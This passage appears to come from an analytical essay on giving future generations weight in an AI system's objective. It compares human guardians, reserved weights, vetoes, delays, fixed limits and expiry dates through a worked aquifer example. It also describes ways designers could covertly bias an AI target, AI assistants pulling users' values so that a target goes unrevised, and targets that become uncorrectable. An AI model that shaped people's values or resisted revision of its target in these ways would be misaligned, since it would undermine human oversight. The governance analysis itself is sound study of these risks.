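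Having environmentalists elect the deputies lets one movement choose the proxy for future generations. González-Ricoy asks why environmentalists would be less short-sighted than other people about schools or poverty, issues that others work on out of concern for future generations. The deputies would vote on every subject but answer only to their own electorate, and he considers the resulting unfairness to other citizens "probably insurmountable".

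Rose lists several variants. One would give charities with more than 50,000 members a tenth of the electorate's weight. Another, for South Korea, would reserve 20 percent of seats and give every citizen a second vote to fill them. That treats citizens equally, but it leaves the choice to the same voters whose short-sightedness was the problem. Kristian Ekeli would reserve 5 percent of seats and let a qualified majority of their holders delay a harmful bill for up to two years. Rose doubts that such deputies would behave very differently from their colleagues, since they would face similar incentives.

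John finds little evidence that giving more power to the young, a seemingly simpler option, would help. Of the 14 studies of age and patience he cites, five found that older people discount the future more, six found that they discount it less, and three found no relationship. In Swiss referendums, a 20-year-old was 10 percent more likely than an 80-year-old to vote for the environment. A survey of 1,213 Americans about pension reform found no effect of age.

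### Drawing lots

Green House's *Guardians of the Future* proposes a body of guardians chosen by lottery, as jurors are. In Rose's summary, they would receive training, serve a single term, and have the power to veto and propose bills. A lottery prevents ministers and campaigners from picking a sympathetic proxy, and members who can't serve twice have no voters to please. Ordinary people also seem able to do this kind of work. Ireland's citizens' assembly prompted a referendum on abortion and substantially shaped the country's climate plan, as John recounts in *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*.

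However, a random sample of living people will share the biases of living people. Setälä expects claims made for future people to carry little weight when they conflict with the interests of most members. She also warns that members may bond and reinforce their shared bias towards the present.

The members would also depend on others for information. In John's version, experts would teach them, archivists would keep their records, and the research staff could outnumber the assembly. Whoever chose the experts and wrote the briefings could bring in an agenda that the lottery had kept out.

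### A narrow mandate

Parliament could instead limit what a proxy may ask for. González-Ricoy thinks a minimum standard of living suits distant generations best, because basic needs are unlikely to change. Preferences are harder to foresee and depend partly on how earlier generations educate later ones. A proxy limited to defending that minimum could oppose a leaking waste store but could not take a position on the Welsh language.

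Someone still has to set the minimum. The philosopher John Rawls wanted each generation to leave later ones what they need to maintain just institutions, while others would require only that later generations avoid deprivation. A proxy who may choose between those standards has a lot of freedom to pursue their own agenda.

A mandate limited to securing a minimum may also be too narrow. If the living could make later people much better off with almost no sacrifice, they probably should, but this proxy could not ask them to. González-Ricoy also acknowledges that if politicians supervise the proxy closely to keep it within its mandate, it loses some of the independence that justified creating it.

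Shoham's aim of keeping options open covers more, but requires someone to judge which options matter. Neither mandate controls which decisions a proxy contests. A proxy allowed to defend only clean water could still pursue a mining company and overlook pollution from its political allies' farms.

### Rival proxies

Setälä suggests putting several proxies for future people into a forum of randomly selected citizens. The proxies could first work out their positions among themselves, then defend them before the whole forum. If one claimed that future people would want a gas field left alone, another could ask how people in 2060 would heat their homes. This reveals conflicts between future people's interests. Rival proxies also have a reason to expose suspicious bargains.

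Rival proxies can't correct an assumption they all share, and whoever appoints them decides how widely they disagree. People alive today judge the argument, so the most persuasive proxy may win without being the most accurate. Argument may also fail to produce a decision, as in the Future Design sessions that deadlocked.

### Rewards that depend on later judgment

John thinks simply telling people to represent future generations may do a lot of good. He cites a Japanese survey in which a sizeable minority of parents chose a different party when voting for their children. But some of the Japanese students with an extra ballot used it for their own benefit. John accepts that a mandate may not be enough, and proposes giving proxies a selfish reason to do the job well.

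John proposes a futures assembly of 100 to 600 citizens, chosen by lottery to serve for three to five years. Some thirty years later, a new assembly would judge their work and set their pension bonuses. One review would extend their horizon by only thirty years, so he links the assemblies in a chain. The 2060 assembly would judge the 2030 assembly, and the 2090 assembly would judge both the 2060 assembly's policies and the fairness of its verdict. Members in 2060 would therefore have a reason to reward policies that people in 2090 will approve of, which would give members in 2030 a reason to look sixty years ahead.

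The chain fails if assemblies enjoy handing out undeserved bonuses too much. In an appendix, the economist Charlotte Siegmann derives the main condition:

γ < 1 − δ

Here γ is how much a member values giving £1 to a predecessor, compared with receiving £1. The discount δ is the share of a bonus's value that a member loses by waiting thirty years for it, partly because the member might die or parliament might abolish the scheme first.

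Suppose that £1 in thirty years is worth 20p today, so 1 − δ is 0.2. To deter an undeserved bonus of £100,000, the next assembly must be able to withhold £100,000 × γ/0.2. If γ is 0.1, this is £50,000, and the threat needed to keep that next assembly honest is £25,000. If γ is 0.3, the threats grow from £150,000 to £225,000 and then £337,500, and eventually become too large for anyone to believe.

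Even when the condition holds, every assembly could pay its predecessors regardless of what they did and expect the same from its successors. John thinks this is unlikely, because members would tend to follow their mandate and the public would demand the repeal of a corrupt scheme. He may be right, but nobody has tried such a system.

Repeal is probably the bigger danger. Most of the abolished guardian offices lasted only a few years, so a bonus due in thirty years would look doubtful. John would give the assembly mainly advisory powers, which should provoke politicians less. John would also have a special panel pay the bonuses even after repeal, though a later parliament could cancel those payments too.

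The first review would also come mostly from people who were already alive when the assembly made its decisions, since anyone over thirty in 2060 was alive in 2030. Only later reviews would come mainly from people born afterwards, and John doubts that the incentives could reach a million years ahead. Still, his is the only one of these proposals that eventually lets people who live with the results judge the proxy. If a powerful AI had locked in its values by then, those people could not change its target, though they could still cut a pension.

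### Manipulating an AI target

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum 2024) classifies the ways to manipulate an AI system that follows a society's combined values. Baum counts as manipulation any action that changes those values to produce a result the manipulator prefers. This includes teaching ethics, so manipulation is not always bad. He distinguishes manipulating the system's design from manipulating its implementation, when the system measures and combines people's values. His categories also fit a target that includes future people.

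| Decision | Stage | Baum's example | A version for future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Design | Give standing only to allies | Count future people as one's allies imagine them |
| Standing | Implementation | Kill rivals | Influence who is born |
| Measurement | Design | Ask loaded questions | Ask the proxy only questions that favour one side |
| Measurement | Implementation | Forcibly assimilate rivals | Shape what later generations learn to value |
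| Aggregation | Design | Gerrymander | Group future people so that a favoured group decides |

Baum lists no example of manipulating aggregation during implementation, because he treats any change to the rule as a change to the design.

A designer who could not openly give a political party extra votes could do so indirectly, by giving future people standing and appointing a proxy who says they share the party's views. Two companies might both appear generous to future people, even though one imagines descendants who prize economic growth and the other imagines descendants who have given it up.

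Baum notes that several rules for standing, measurement and aggregation may be ethically defensible, so designers can work out which one favours them and then defend it on principle. There are respectable reasons, for instance, both for counting only the next century's people and for counting everyone for ten thousand years. Outsiders would read the designers' reasons without knowing that the designers had checked the results first. Baum compares such biased systems to the sham elections that authoritarian rulers hold to look legitimate.

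Governments have also tried to influence who is born. Baum mentions forced sterilisation in many countries, and an Israeli fertility policy that aimed partly to maintain a Jewish majority. A target that counted everyone equally once they were born would add another motive to do so. If two communities of 5 million had equal influence and one grew to 15 million, it would hold three quarters of their combined influence. If AI systems gained standing, someone could enlarge a favoured group by copying software.

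Past violence has probably already affected present-indexed targets. Baum argues that Indigenous peoples tend to value future generations more than other people do, and that they would make up a larger share of humanity if genocide had not killed so many. If so, those killings lowered c̄.

Shaping the values of later generations is harder to condemn, since every generation educates the next. But an AI system could use schools and the media to instill whatever values its proxy had predicted.

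Baum concludes that designers need a separate standard for telling good manipulation from bad. They can't take it from society's combined values, because the manipulator changes those values. For example, a rule that gives standing only to living adults doesn't forbid killing some of them, since the dead no longer count. It also doesn't forbid preventing the birth of people with unwelcome values. Designers would need a law or an independent moral principle to forbid that.

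Baum suggests, among other options, a hybrid system that mainly pursues a fixed goal, such as total well-being, and follows people's values where doing so reduces well-being only slightly. Appointing a friendly proxy would have less effect on such a system. But its designers could write their own agenda into the fixed goal, and Baum accepts that any ethical framework may be open to manipulation at the design stage.

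## Ways to give future people weight in an AI target, compared on one example

Any safeguard on choosing a proxy can fail, so designers would also want to know how much damage a bad proxy could do. The damage depends on which power they give the proxy, as an invented example shows.

An AI system plans the water supply of a dry region above an aquifer, a layer of rock that holds water. It can drain the aquifer (A), draw water moderately (B), or draw water moderately and fund a project that the proxy for future people favours, such as a museum (C). The numbers are hypothetical.

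| | A: drain | B: draw moderately | C: draw moderately and fund the museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to present people | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| True value to future people | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Proxy's report | −20 | 0 | 15 |

The proxy reports the harm from draining truthfully, but claims that future people would get 15 points of value from a museum that is worth nothing to them. The proxy may believe this claim. The true values add up to −10 for A, 8 for B and 5 for C, so B is the best option.

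Real planning is much messier, but published models simplify in similar ways. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) defines an aligned AI as one that always maximises expected future welfare, discounting later welfare. It assumes that the set of people and their values never change, so the model includes no births.

### Reserved weight

A reserved weight is a fixed share of the total weight in an AI target that designers set aside for future people. Call the share λ. The proxy supplies the values, and the system scores each option like this:

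score = (1 − λ) × value to present people + λ × proxy's report

A then scores 10 − 30λ, B scores 8 − 8λ and C scores 5 + 10λ.

| λ | A | B | C | Planner picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 5 | A |
| 0.05 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 5.5 | A |
| 0.1 | 7 | 7.2 | 6 | B |
| 0.2 | 4 | 6.4 | 7 | C |
| 0.2, with an honest report | 4 | 6.4 | 4 | B |

B beats A when 8 − 8λ > 10 − 30λ, which requires λ > 1/11. B beats C when 8 − 8λ > 5 + 10λ, which requires λ < 1/6. The planner therefore makes the best choice only if the reserved weight is between about 9 and 17 percent. The upper limit exists only because the proxy exaggerates. With an honest report, C would score 5 − 5λ and could never beat B, so any weight above 1/11 would work.

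None of the guardians that Rose compared had a vote, so the closest parallel to a reserved weight is the plans for reserved seats in parliament. In *Constitutional Experiments*, Ekeli (2009) suggests reserving 5 percent of seats. A 5 percent weight would be too small to save the aquifer, but the 20 percent in the South Korean plan would be enough to build the museum. Seats differ somewhat from weights, though, because a small party can decide a close vote but not a lopsided one.

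A reserved weight misses any harm that the proxy fails to report. It also allows large harms to future people if, after weighting, they are smaller than the gains to the living. At a weight of 0.1, the planner would drain the aquifer even if future people lost 17 points and the living gained only 2.

### Why nobody can set the weight in advance

The same calculation works for other numbers. Let g be what the living gain from A compared with B, and H the harm that A does to future people. Let k be what the living lose from C compared with B, and G the benefit that the proxy falsely claims for C. B wins when

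g / (g + H) < λ < k / (k + G)

In the example, g is 2, H is 20, k is 3 and G is 15. If the real harm were 10 instead of 20, the lower limit would rise to 1/6 and no weight would produce B. No weight would produce B either if the proxy gave the museum 30 points instead of 15, because the upper limit would fall to 1/11.

Designers have to choose λ before they know which decisions the system will face, and g, k, G and H all change from one decision to the next. They can ask living people about g and k. They would not need a proxy if they already knew G and H, but they rely on the proxy for H, and the proxy is the person least likely to tell them G.

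The proxy can also adjust its report once it knows the weight. At λ = 0.1, any claim above 27 for the museum makes C win. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows the same weakness in methods that train AI models on many people's comparisons of possible answers. In its example, one rater disagrees with all the others and gets their way by overstating a preference about something nobody really cares about, much like the museum. The resulting model can be almost arbitrarily bad for the group. But a method that removes every reason to misreport may, in the worst case with ten raters, achieve no more than a tenth of the best possible welfare.

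Designers could cap reports at 20 points either way. C would then score at most 6.5 at λ = 0.1, and B would win with 7.2, but a harm of 200 would also count as only 20. Restricting the proxy to reporting harms wouldn't solve the problem either. At λ = 0.2, a proxy who invented a harm of 13 for B and added one point to the harm from A would still get the museum chosen.

Several proxies would be harder to corrupt than one. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a training method based on the median of the raters' values, which a single extreme report hardly changes. If three proxies valued the museum at 0, 0 and 15, the median would be 0 and B would win. Two of the three could still control the median if they shared an agenda.

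### Vetoes and floors

Designers could instead let the proxy block options. With an unlimited veto, this proxy would block A and B, leaving the planner with C. The living would lose 3 points compared with B, and future people would gain nothing. No guardian in Rose's comparison had this power. The closest equivalent is the veto that Green House proposed for guardians chosen by lottery. An unlimited veto also wouldn't protect against harm from the proxy's own project, because the proxy would be unlikely to object even if the museum's foundations polluted the aquifer.

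A limited veto would cover only measurable harms on a published list, such as taking more water than rain replaces. The proxy could block A but not B, and the planner would choose B over C by 8 points to 5. The false claim about the museum's benefits would have no effect, because this veto depends only on listed harms. Hungary's first ombudsman worked roughly this way. He usually relied on pollution limits and planning rules, but an authority or a court had the last word.

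A limited veto misses anything that is not on its list. If officials at the Giant Mine had written such a list in 1951, they would surely have included arsenic in the snow but might well have left out melting permafrost.

A floor has a similar effect inside the calculation. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study systems that maximise total welfare on condition that nobody falls below a set level. They prove that such a system behaves as if it gave extra weight only to the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. The designers' choice of floor determines the extra weight, so they don't have to guess λ. If the planner must keep future people at zero or above, it rejects A and picks B. The 15 points for the museum don't matter because people above the floor get no extra weight.

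Wojtowicz and colleagues tried this on 2,387 people's preferences about language models' answers. Ordinary training left some people worse off than a model that chose at random would have. The floors prevented harm beyond the chosen level but lowered average welfare, and stricter floors lowered it more. Most of this loss came from protecting a small number of people.

The researchers used real people's choices. For future people, a proxy would have to report whether an option takes them below the floor, and a dishonest proxy could rule out B by giving it a value of −1, leaving only C. A floor is therefore safe only if other people can also measure the harm, which again requires the list.

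### Delay

A suspensive veto lowers the value of an option by delaying it. Suppose the proxy can contest any option, and the resulting delay reduces that option's present value by d points.

If d is below 2, the planner drains the aquifer anyway, because A still scores more than 8. If d is between 2 and 5, the proxy's best move is to contest only A, so that B wins. Contesting B as well would put A ahead again, by 10 − d to 8 − d. If d is above 5, the proxy can contest both, which pushes both scores below 5, and the museum wins. So a moderate d protects future people better than a large one.

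The order of events matters too. If the planner has to discard A for good before it can consider B, the proxy can contest A first and B afterwards. B then survives only if 8 − d is more than 5, which narrows the safe range to between 2 and 3.

Israel's commissioner had this power, and a delay there became a more serious setback for a bill as the end of a session approached. But the penalty a delay imposes does not depend on the size of the harm to future people. If draining the aquifer were worth 14 points to the living, a delay that subtracted 4 points would not stop it, whether future people stood to lose 20 points or 20,000.

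Designers of an AI target might borrow a proposal from Ekeli that needs no special proxy for future people. A third of a parliament's members could postpone a law until after the next election if they believed it would seriously harm later people. They could also demand a referendum, in which voters would judge the objection. In an AI version, a third of a public panel could postpone a change to the target until a new panel had considered it. An AI planner has no parliamentary session, so designers would have to decide what it would lose from a delay. The proposal spreads power among people with different agendas, but a third of a panel could also use it to obstruct changes they dislike for other reasons.

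### A duty to answer

A duty to answer would require the planner, or the company that runs it, to publish its reasons for rejecting the proxy's objection. The Welsh commissioner and Belgium's council both have this kind of power. The duty doesn't change any scores directly, so A still wins with 10. B wins only if the publicity lowers A's value to present people by more than 2 points, perhaps because they become ashamed of how they are treating their descendants. The proxy's agenda does little damage, because C would have to gain more than 3 points to beat B, and the proxy would have to defend the museum in public.

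Publicity may work even when few people read the answers. Ekeli quotes the political theorist Robert Goodin, who argues that people who expect to defend a choice in public first consider how they would justify it. Jon Elster, another political theorist, writes of the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". Politicians who only pretend to care about the public interest still avoid proposals they could not defend, and some eventually come to believe what they say.

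Software can't be embarrassed by the reasons it has to publish. A language model could write a polished defence of draining the aquifer in seconds, and a system that makes thousands of decisions a day would publish more reasons than anyone could read. The duty would probably work better if it fell on a named manager, but it would still miss harms that living people know about and are willing to accept.

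### Fixed limits without a proxy

Designers could also write the protection into the target instead of appointing someone. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) separate the step of scoring a machine's options from the step of filtering out impermissible ones. (This is Kevin Baum, not the Seth Baum who wrote about standing.) A rule against taking more water than the rain replaces would filter out A, and the planner would choose B.

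A fixed limit gives the same result here as a limited veto, but it doesn't depend on a proxy doing their job. That matters because the proxy's post may be empty, as it was in Israel after 2006. In the next table, an empty post means that nobody objects to anything and the planner treats every missing report as zero.

| Design | Proxy with an agenda | Honest proxy | Empty post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved weight of 0.1 | B | B | A |
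| Reserved weight of 0.2 | C | B | A |
| Unlimited veto | C | B | A |
| Limited veto | B | B | A |
| Delay that costs 4 points | B | B | A |
| Delay that costs 6 points | C | B | A |
| Duty to answer, if publicity costs A 3 points | B | B | A |
| Fixed limit | B | B | B |

The example makes fixed limits look better than they are, because its author knew what the harm would be. A real limit misses every harm that its writers did not foresee, and there is no proxy to notice those harms. The closest comparison is Hungary's Constitutional Court, which strikes down laws that conflict with the constitution's protection of natural resources. Unlike a fixed limit, however, the Court can interpret a broad phrase in a new case, and it needs somebody to bring that case.

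A limit can also be too strict. In a severe drought, every option might take more water than the rain replaces. Baum and Slavkovik point out that a machine needs a fallback for these cases, such as choosing the least objectionable option, asking for outside advice or postponing the decision. Whoever writes the fallback also decides how strictly the limit applies.

Leaving out the proxy doesn't remove the problem of someone's own agenda either. Seth Baum observes that when designers build in an ethical view of their own choosing, they are the only people with standing. González-Ricoy warns in *Legitimate Intergenerational Constitutionalism* that constitutions can impose the founding generation's will on later ones. Suppose that people in 2150 get cheap fresh water from the sea and want to drain the aquifer and use it for storage. A planner with a permanent limit would refuse, even though the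 limit was set on their behalf.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues more broadly that no fixed set of principles can completely represent human values. It still accepts written principles for AI systems that people use as tools. A water planner that answers to a local authority is arguably such a tool, but one that runs the region by itself is not.

### Reopening the target

A target that expired unless people renewed it would let people in 2150 change the rule about the aquifer. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) recommends such expiry dates for major new laws and institutions, for example after 20 years. Thomas Jefferson argued that every law should lapse after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill also cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with an interim agreement, started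 negotiating a permanent one after five years and brought it into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project because the first agreement was temporary.

Reopening the target later doesn't change the planner's first decision, so without other protection the planner still picks A. If draining takes 40 years and the target expires after 20, people born in the meantime can help save the remaining half of the water, but if draining takes 15 years, the water will be gone before the target expires. Reopening therefore misses quick, irreversible harms, which fixed limits handle best. The two work well together because a limit can protect the water until the next review, when people can relax it if it no longer makes sense.

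The nearest parallel among the public bodies is in Wales, where each new government must publish new well-being objectives. MacAskill concedes that interest groups might spend enormous sums to gain influence just before a renewal date. He also notes that Jefferson's argument relies on generations dying, so it would not apply if the present generation were immortal.

A subtler difficulty is that an AI system may influence the people who review it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled a population where everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values and gradually updates it. It also pulls the user towards that estimate, which is always slightly out of date. Meanwhile, the conditions of life change and people try to adapt.

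It follows from their equations that, when conditions change at a steady pace, people lag behind them by a distance proportional to

1 + α/r

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull and r is the speed at which it updates its picture. If α is 0.3 and r is 0.05, people lag seven times as far behind as they would without assistants. If the assistants update ten times faster, the figure falls to 1.6. This is a mathematical model with invented settings, so it can't show how large the effect would be in practice. But it gives a reason to worry that people who reopen a target after 20 years would simply renew it, partly because the system had kept their values close to those of their parents.

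### Where each design could act

No company's language model chooses its answers with a formula in which someone could set λ to 0.1, so designers would have to apply these ideas at some stage of building the model.

Fixed limits, the list for a limited veto, and an expiry date would be the easiest to put into a written specification such as OpenAI's Model Spec. A company could also write that future people's interests count for a tenth of the total, but nobody would have a good way to check whether the model had followed that instruction.

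A company could reserve a weight for future people through its choice of raters. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that training on pooled comparisons has the same overall effect as answering each question the way a randomly chosen rater would. They point out that companies already set people's weights by deciding who joins the pool. If one comparison in ten came from raters who answered on behalf of future people, future people would, in a sense, have a weight of 0.1.

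The aquifer shows why this might not help. Each comparison records which option a rater prefers, but not by how much. The nine raters who answer for themselves would choose A over B for the sake of 2 points, and the tenth would choose B because of a harm of 20. The model would favour A by nine to one, even if the harm were 20,000. Wojtowicz and colleagues identify this situation, in which a small group cares intensely and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite, as the worst case for such a rule. One advantage of the method is that, if raters always choose the option they prefer, those who speak for future people gain nothing by exaggerating.

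Hiring more raters would not solve the problem. In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) treats raters as a sample of the population that the model should represent, and proves that a large enough sample comes close to the views of the whole population. But even a very large sample includes only people who are alive.

A duty to answer suits the evaluation stage, when a company tests a model before release. The proxy could run its own tests and publish the results, and the company would have to respond. *Story Imprinting* (2026) already includes a relevant question about whether proposals such as future-generations commissioners fit democratic traditions or reduce accountability, and its scoring identifies answers that favour people alive now or soon. But a model could answer that question thoughtfully and still propose a plan that drains the aquifer, so testing its plans would be more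 useful.

The timing of such tests matters. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, suggest checking at intervals how well an AI system has served different people. In one of their examples, evaluators multiply together everyone's satisfaction at every check, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. This would penalise a plan that leaves one generation with nothing, but only if somebody checks on that generation. A plan that drains the aquifer would pass every check until the water ran out, so evaluators would have to simulate later decades using forecasts.

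A veto or a delay fits best at release, when the company decides whether to put a model into use. This power might be too strong, because postponing a release could cost a company so much that it would agree to unrelated demands, such as paying for a museum. A release also combines thousands of behaviours in one decision, so a proxy might have to accept a bad policy on water to get a good one on nuclear waste. *Institutions for Future Generations* lists a possible compromise for parliaments, an extra chamber that could vote only on matters of long-term importance and could not introduce laws. A proxy with a similar restriction could delay a model's water planning but not its recipes, although someone would have to decide which behaviours count as long-term.

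### Who would appoint the proxy

At present, the company building the AI would decide how to apply these methods. MacAskill thinks the most obvious arrangement for a project that builds superintelligence is for its governing board to have the final say, including when the AI's constitution is unclear or needs changing. That board would probably also appoint the proxy, and could choose someone who shares its tastes or never objects. It would probably interpret the list of harms and set the date for reopening the target.

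The more power a proxy for future people has, the more important it is that someone outside the company appoints it. A company could reasonably recruit the raters who answer on behalf of future people if it publishes how it chose them. It should not choose the person who can stop its own releases, because controlling that appointment would benefit the company more than the veto would benefit future people. A parliament, a court or a lottery could make the choice, but a company that operates in many countries would have to deal with many parliaments. MacAskill would prefer that several countries build superintelligence together, or that one country does so with power widely distributed inside it. Either arrangement would at least give the proxy more than one group to address.

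### Where the comparison with government breaks down

Israel got rid of its commissioner by leaving the post empty, but people may be unable to revise an AI target at all. MacAskill expects that advanced AI could enforce some commitments indefinitely. If the planner faced the same choice every year and no one could correct the proxy's excessive weight, the living would lose 3 points every year.

Dismissing the proxy might not end the proxy's influence. If developers have trained a model on the proxy's answers, those answers keep influencing the model until someone retrains it, whereas a commissioner's opinions stop when the commissioner leaves office. A proxy who works outside the model, by testing it or delaying its release, is easier to replace. This is a reason to prefer outside powers, such as a duty to answer or a limited veto, to a reserved weight, even when the weight would produce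 the right choice.

Before the company fixes the target, the proxy for future people is more likely to be too easy to dismiss than too hard, because a company can drop an adviser in an afternoon, without the parliamentary vote that Hungary needed. Once the target is hard to revise, the proxy could become too hard to dismiss.

The threat of abolition probably also restrained the public guardians, as Shoham's caution about delaying bills suggests. A proxy who could not lose the job would have less reason to be careful. Designs that work well even with a self-interested proxy, such as the limited veto, therefore matter more for AI than they did in Israel or Hungary.

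An AI planner might make more decisions in a minute than Shoham's office examined in five years, and no human proxy could read them all. Designers would have to choose between general rules, which miss unforeseen harms, and a simulated proxy, which makes guesses about future people that nobody can check.

Finally, the public guardians usually had help from institutions much older than they were. Hungary's ombudsman could turn to the courts, and the Welsh commissioner has the Senedd to press ministers for better answers. A proxy for an AI target would need similar institutions with the authority to overrule a company, and in most places somebody would have to create them first.
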